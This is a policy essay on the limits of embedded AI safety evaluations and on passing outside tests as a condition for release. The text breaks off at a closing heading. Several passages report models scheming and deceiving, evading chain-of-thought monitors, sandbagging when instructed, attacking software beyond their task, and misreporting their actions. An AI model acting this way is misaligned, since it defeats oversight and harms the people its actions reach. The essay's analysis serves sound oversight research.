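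At OpenAI, Apollo can examine relevant code and data, records of training runs, and intermediate versions of a model. It wants to find out whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. But UA.News reports that the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. OpenAI can also withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or is intellectual property.

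Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish what she said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep facts that nobody wrote down from being published.

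Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models, even though internal models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and it can take disputes to the committee.

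METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but its work will be limited to a single training run and governed by agreed terms. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the work is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

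Most critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and is glad OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements do not meet the September commitment. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

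OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which gives some support to the expectation that the relationships will deepen, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

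In November, Apollo described its agreement as an ambitious first step. By 4 December, Apollo's tone had changed, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, reportedly said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could perhaps say something about whether this part of training rewards subversion, but very little about whether subversion has occurred during internal use.

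A narrow assessment can still be useful. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception miss obvious cases, that finding is valid despite the assessment's six-week limit. A favourable report would need more caution, because it would cover only what OpenAI had agreed to let the assessors examine. OpenAI could mislead readers by advertising such a report as an assessment of the company's safety.

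### Who can talk to the evaluators

Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She says only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seem to have permission to interview employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they can have a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news has to accept that management will know about the contact. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally.

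An earlier dispute drew more attention to these rules. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the previous week. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical point of contact for the outside investigators.

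OpenAI says it dismissed them because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns.

The three say the stated reasons were pretexts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In an open letter covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They said they were not the source of a press report about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They added that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive.

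OpenAI has not published the evidence for its account, and the former employees cannot prove its motives from outside the company. The two accounts may both be partly true, since a company could have a valid complaint about confidential information and also be less forgiving of employees who work closely with critics.

Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. The three wrote that OpenAI's public handling of the matter had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and that employees no longer knew where they stood. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and its November agreements include METR, which Balesni had feared it would cut off. Korbak still said that Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back"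 the promise.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that staff should treat the evaluators as they would colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is a better starting point, but it won't really be tested until an employee tells METR something that embarrasses the company.

### Companies that choose their assessors

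Both companies choose who assesses them. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with this choice could favour assessors who are unlikely to cause trouble. Even if it doesn't, an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be polite, as METR's account of its spring pilot shows.

Companies want some control over evaluators partly because they worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Weak security at an evaluator is also a risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its access to public models in 2026 and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify background checks and secure equipment, but they are a weaker reason to let a company choose its evaluator, since a regulator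 or an independent body could make the appointment and require the same precautions.

For some assessors, depending on AI companies for access seems to be a bigger problem than depending on them for money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, so it is unlikely to need any one company's fees. But neither can study a company's internal models without the company's permission.

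Goodfire has a less independent role. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its findings will still be more useful as engineering advice than as an outside judgement on OpenAI.

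Another objection is that the team is too small. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and would inevitably leave some unread. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

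Krell's objection applies most to reassuring conclusions, because METR can report a serious problem even if it has read only a small part of the record. METR also lacks the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss. Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement, and no law obliges it to continue.

### Written standards

OpenAI is right that embedded evaluators have few settled rules to follow. The closest they have is AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. This serves the same purpose as the audit cards that Staufer and colleagues proposed, but it does not require OpenAI to grant better conditions. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)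 calls an essential part of the agreement.

In September, OpenAI published its own rules for outside assessors, setting out four areas it wanted them to examine and seven principles for their work, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds protocols on scope, secure workplaces, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

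Giving a company time to fix a fault before publishing it makes sense if the details would help an attacker, but less so if the finding is that the company's earlier safety claim was wrong. In that case there is no security hole to close, and customers may be relying on the claim. Security researchers commonly set a deadline after which they publish whether or not the company has fixed the fault. Embedded evaluators could do the same, with a short deadline for findings that would not help attackers.

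## How outside tests have figured in release decisions

Embedded evaluators can criticise a developer's safety claims, but the developer decides whether to release a model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 after an outside evaluator advised against deploying an early version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than four weeks later. No outside result alone determined any of these decisions.

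### Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version of the model. Apollo thought this version was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. But Apollo wrote that when deception was useful, the model "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model", either inside Anthropic or to customers. *notes on claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage and Anthropic's reply.

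Anthropic replied that its staff had observed much the same behaviour. It said Apollo's findings arose largely, but not entirely, because the snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. Anthropic had not yet corrected this fault when Apollo ran its tests. The company released the finished model on 22 May and published Apollo's advice in the system card, as Fortune (2025) reported.

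Apollo's advice and Anthropic's decision therefore concerned different versions. Anthropic could accept all of Apollo's findings and still release a model in which it had fixed the fault, but someone then had to check the fix. A commenter in *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. The card did contain Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment, so the company had its own evidence about the finished model.

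It is unclear whether the snapshot failed Apollo's test. It passed if the question was whether it could cause a catastrophe, but failed if the question was whether it deceived people too often, though nobody had set a limit for deception in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own tests first slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

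OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on benchmarks and on assessments by experts, in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

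Reaching the threshold did not prevent the release, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and it limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. In a test OpenAI based on the July attack on Hugging Face, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

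OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform in tests, it could do so without detection. The company said it took this trend seriously, but added that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

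The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested Astra before its public release. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. AISI gave the model cybersecurity tasks in an environment simulated by other AI models, so nothing it did could affect real systems. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

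The publication date does not show when OpenAI learned of AISI's finding, and OpenAI may well have known of it when it decided to go ahead. The security company Socket was already writing about such attacks on 4 September, the day after the launch, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September mentions external testing of the safeguards but names no outside evaluator. Customers who began using Astra in early September could not yet read AISI's own account.

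OpenAI and AISI had tested a similar tendency, but Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits in OpenAI's test and much worse in AISI's. Both results may be accurate, since the scenarios differed and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning the general rule. But if the law had made one of these tests the condition for release, whether Astra could be released would have depended on which test was chosen. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

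### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests. The newer model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

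OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results, but the public cannot check the decision. Jain said the model had got worse in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the original report did not name them, so outsiders do not know what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell.

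OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by pulling Astra 6.1. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. Deciding whether to release a model that customers want and competitors already match would be a harder test of a developer's judgement.

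### The case for letting a pass suffice

A law that let companies release any model that passed an approved outside test would have advantages over the way these three decisions were made. Developers would know the standard before they spent money on training. With Opus 4, there was no agreed limit on deception against which to compare Apollo's advice or Anthropic's decision.

The rule would also treat companies equally. OpenAI says it accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now want common standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. Under their proposal, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever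 a model was about to exceed a set level of capability. They do not propose treating a test score as sufficient, and they do not say how anyone would enforce the requirement.

A third advantage is that developers would no longer judge themselves. OpenAI set the threshold that Astra reached, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough, although it stood to gain from the release. An official who weighs each case might be less biased than the developer, but a fixed score leaves less room to favour a national champion or give in to pressure.

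Finally, a test can be quick. AISI estimates that its lightest tier of testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. METR's review of a single chapter of Anthropic's February risk report took nine weeks. Delay has drawbacks, even for safety, because the people who protect computer systems also want the best models.

### What the rule takes for granted

The argument works only if the test covers every serious danger. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Astra's results show how a partial test could mislead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the security lab's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket.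 A regulator who treated that as a pass would have cleared the model, even though OpenAI's own experts had seen it break into a hardened browser.

The tester must also bring out the model's full ability. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs it completed, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Its median run took 42.6 hours, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI adds that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. A model may also detect that it is being tested and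 deliberately perform below its ability.

The version that passes also has to be the version that customers get, with the same safeguards. If Apollo had approved the early snapshot of Opus 4, that would have been little evidence about the finished model. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which developers can provide earlier, but says there is no settled definition of when a proxy is similar enough to the final model. The product can change after release too. By 29 September, OpenAI had added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A pass for a chatbot would not necessarily apply to an agent that works unattended all day.

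The pass mark must also correspond to real harm. AISI says it cannot estimate risk from test results without a detailed account of how the harm would come about, which often depends on things outside the model, such as who is likely to misuse it. OpenAI favours basing common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is even less closely tied to harm. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable, but perplexity does not measure how much harm it could do. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

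No current test comes close to meeting all four conditions for the most capable models, but most of the rule's advantages do not depend on meeting them. Regulators can publish requirements in advance and apply them to everyone without treating a pass as proof of safety. The objection to developers judging their own models is a reason to give the decision to an outsider, who could consider more than one score.

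### What passing and failing are worth

An invented example shows why a pass and a failure should be treated differently. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The table compares two tests that each wrongly fail 5% of the safe models, or 45. One test catches 80% of the dangerous models and the other catches 40%.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 80 | 40 |
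| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 20 / 875 = 2.3% | 60 / 915 = 6.6% |
| Share of failing models that are dangerous | 80 / 125 = 64% | 40 / 85 = 47% |

Before any test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 10%. Passing the weaker test lowers that chance only to 6.6%, because most dangerous models also pass. Failing it is still a useful warning. It raises the chance to 47%, because safe models rarely fail.

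Whether a 2.3% chance of danger is acceptable depends on how the loss from releasing a dangerous model compares with the loss from delay. Suppose delaying a model causes a loss of one unit and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 100. Releasing a model that has passed the better test then has an expected loss of 2.3 units (2.3% of 100), so waiting is better. If a dangerous model would cause a loss of only 20 units, the expected loss falls to about 0.46 and release makes sense. After the weaker test, the expected loss would be 1.3 units, so waiting would be better.

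A pass can therefore be enough to justify release when the test is good and the possible damage is modest. With the better test, a pass justifies release if the harm would be less than about 44 times as bad as the delay. Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would be far more than 44 times as bad as most delays. A failure justifies a delay even when the stakes are low. With the better test, the harm would only have to be 1.6 times as bad as the delay.

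Failing an outside test justifies holding a model back while someone investigates, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. It does not prove that the model is dangerous, since 36% of the models that fail the better test are safe. A delay is still justified because the company can end it as soon as the investigation clears the model, whereas it cannot undo damage that customers have already done with a released model.

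A second test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Two independent tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models would let through 4 of the 100, and 0.5% of the models that passed both would be dangerous. But if the second test misses the same 20 models as the first, all 20 still get through. This could happen if the models recognise tests and behave well in all of them.

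Real testing is also harder than the example suggests, because nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous or what share of those a given test would catch. To measure how many a test catches, testers would need many models already known to be dangerous.

### What evaluators say their results do not certify

AISI has said that evaluations are a key tool for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient but do not certify safety. Its recent reports on Astra give the same caution about particular results.

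AISI said the main limitation of the attack simulations was that Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that the environment was artificial. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but it did not claim to know how often. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often customers would see an attack, because AISI had turned off the relevant standard safeguards, which OpenAI designed to block such behaviour.

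AISI had built these tests around incidents that had already happened. It warned that a full assessment would also have to find failures no earlier model had shown, which it called an "urgent and open technical question". Passing these tests therefore doesn't rule out new kinds of misconduct, though failing them still shows that a model has a problem.

Most of the caveats on Zero Energy warn against reading too much danger into the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, and no security team was watching it or responding. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He still called the result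 a significant step up.

METR was similarly careful about GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of its three estimates robust. These evaluators limit their conclusions to a stated model under stated conditions. A regulator who treated one of their results as permission to release a model would be claiming more for that result than the evaluators do.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, long used in safety-critical industries, in which a test score is one piece of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context, so a case for giving Astra to a few trusted testers would not justify giving everyone the same access.

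*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a developer can at first argue, mainly from capability tests, that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will contain it or that the model will not use its abilities to cause such harm. Astra was past the first stage, so a rule based only on a capability score would have kept it from customers however good its safeguards were.

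On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings surprises that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

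卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The company must write a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not answer a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a problem emerges that could invalidate the case.

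The proposal concerns training, but the same method can apply to a release. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's public reasons for releasing Astra, which predate the proposal, fit into three claims:

| Claim | OpenAI's evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
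| Attackers cannot get serious help from Astra | It refused 91.5% of requests in tests of forbidden cyber help; filters and limited access add protection | It did not refuse the other 8.5% |
| Astra will not attack anyone on its own | It made no attempt in the test based on the Hugging Face attack | It attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of AISI's simulations |
| Monitoring will stop it if it tries | Monitors check its reasoning and actions and can halt them | It could sometimes evade monitors when told to |

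The weaknesses in the second and third claims make each other worse. If Astra attacks on its own more often than OpenAI's tests suggested, the case depends more on monitoring, and OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Setting out the claims together shows this, while neither OpenAI's score of zero nor AISI's score of 29.2% would show it alone. A safety case also makes clear how the developer must respond to an outside result. Because AISI's finding counts against one claim, the developer has to strengthen that claim, rely on another or withdraw the model.

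The main objection is that a safety case returns the judgement to the developer. OpenAI's staff choose the claims, collect the evidence, write the dissent and hold the vetoes. A leader can veto a training run, but no outsider has to approve it. Persuasive writing can also make a weak case look strong, and safety cases have no pass mark. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledged in 2024 that the method was at an early stage and needed more research before anyone could establish best practices.

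Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold it alone. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He worries that listing known risks encourages people to overlook others, and he doubts that following every guideline would be a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

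OpenAI's guidelines open its safety cases to internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check whether the argument holds. But in its November account, the company says only that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes the embedded assessments it arranged that month as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo's assignment comes closest to an outside test of a safety case, because it examines four specific claims about subversion. Apollo can report that a claim fails, but OpenAI would still decide what to do about the model.

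An independent reviewer could take over that last step without going back to a single score. The developer, which knows the system best, would write the case for release, and the reviewer would decide whether the evidence supported it. The reviewer could also name a few tests in advance that the model must not fail. This would be slower than a fixed pass mark, and reviewers could disagree. They would also need to be able to reject a case without losing their access to the company.

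## Credit ratings, environmental audits and hospital report cards

Someone would have to appoint and pay an independent reviewer of AI safety cases, and the law would have to specify how much the reviewer's verdict counted. Other fields have tried several arrangements. American financial law once made private credit ratings decisive, but later stopped doing so. The Indian state of Gujarat experimented with who chose and paid its pollution auditors. Los Angeles graded its restaurants, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients, and researchers then studied whether publishing this information affected people's health.

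### Credit ratings with the force of law

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that, by some accounts, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch provide about 98% of all ratings. The agencies at first sold their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s they have mostly charged the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt.

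US regulators began to rely on ratings in the 1930s. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began using ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Relying on ratings saved officials from judging thousands of bonds themselves. But many banks, insurers and pension funds could now hold a security only if its rating was high enough, so issuers needed the rating whether or not investors learned anything from it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that these legal requirements put pressure on the agencies to inflate their ratings. The law also barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' rating models.

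The agencies had a financial reason to give in to the pressure. If they had exposed the growing risk in mortgage securities, investors might have bought fewer of them, and the agencies would have had fewer to rate.

A mortgage-backed security passes on the payments from a large pool of home loans to investors. Banks divided each security into slices, so that investors in the top slice were paid first and those in the bottom slice took the first losses. The lower slices became hard to sell, so banks bundled them with lower slices from other securities into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, which they divided in the same way. The rating agencies gave the top slices of these new securities their highest rating, triple-A, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes.

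The risk of a bundled security depends heavily on whether its parts fail independently. Suppose a bundle contains ten low-rated slices, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the top slice of the bundle loses money only if at least six fail. The chance of a loss is about 1 in 6,800 if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if all ten fail together. When house prices fell across much of the country, many of these securities failed together.

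From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave a triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, more than half of those it rated. In July 2007, Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds, then thousands, of mortgage securities, and they eventually cut "the vast majority" of the triple-A ratings to junk, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee blamed these downgrades for triggering the collapse of the market. HousingWire quotes its finding that inaccurate triple-A ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis".

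### The defence of ratings, and section 939A

Defenders of the agencies can reply that ratings were one failure among many. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the collapse of the housing bubble triggered the crisis, and that low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages had inflated the bubble. But Senate investigators found that analysts at Moody's and S&P had known about the rising risks in the years before the crash, so the agencies did not simply share everyone else's mistake.

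The evidence suggests that reputation is a weak check on rating agencies, although their defenders also argue that investors will stop trusting an agency that misleads them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

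The better defence of credit ratings is practical. A small pension fund cannot analyse thousands of home loans, and a rating gives it an outside opinion on a common scale. The fund may do worse if it has to judge for itself.

Congress nevertheless told every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its regulations with its own standard of creditworthiness. This requirement is in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010 (UNSW, *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*). According to ThinkAdvisor (2011), the reason was concern that excessive reliance on ratings had made the crisis worse. Most of Dodd-Frank added rules, but this section deletes text from existing ones (Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*).

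The Federal Reserve found 46 references to credit ratings in its own regulations. The SEC removed ratings from its rules on brokers' finances in 2014, but from a rule on trading during securities offerings only in 2023. The trading rule now relies on credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, said the new standard was designed to minimise evasion and manipulation. But a firm that assesses its own assets also has a conflict of interest, because it gains from a favourable result. Outside the United States, the Basel standards for bank capital still use external ratings, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

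Section 939A changed how much a rating counts in law but not who pays for it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank did little about the conflict of interest. The Senate investigators wanted the SEC to go further and rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings.

A law that allowed the release of any AI model with a passing score would create much the same pressure. Developers would need the pass more than the information behind it, and would prefer evaluators who gave it readily. They could also train their models for the test, much as banks designed securities to obtain a high rating. The comparison is weaker for fees, since some AI evaluators don't charge any. It also does not hold for the SEC ranking, because bonds default often enough to show which agency predicts best, but nobody has a comparable record for AI evaluators.

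### Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

Gujarat tried changing the assessor's incentives instead. Since 1996 it has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which is supposed to measure the plant's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules look strict, because the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

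Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably had not taken all the readings they reported.

In 2009, Duflo and her colleagues began a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules.

| | Usual rules | Rules in the experiment |
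|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, with the most accurate auditors earning most |
| Who rechecked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |

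Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual rules. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

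Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Several very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

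Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern matches how the regulator penalized plants. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator acted on bad readings.

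The experiment tested all the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although eligibility for it was not varied at random. The researchers think the rules depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have looked for a lenient one even with fixed fees. Without rechecks, auditors would probably have kept the higher pay without reporting more accurately. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with auditors.

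### Could AI developers have assigned auditors?

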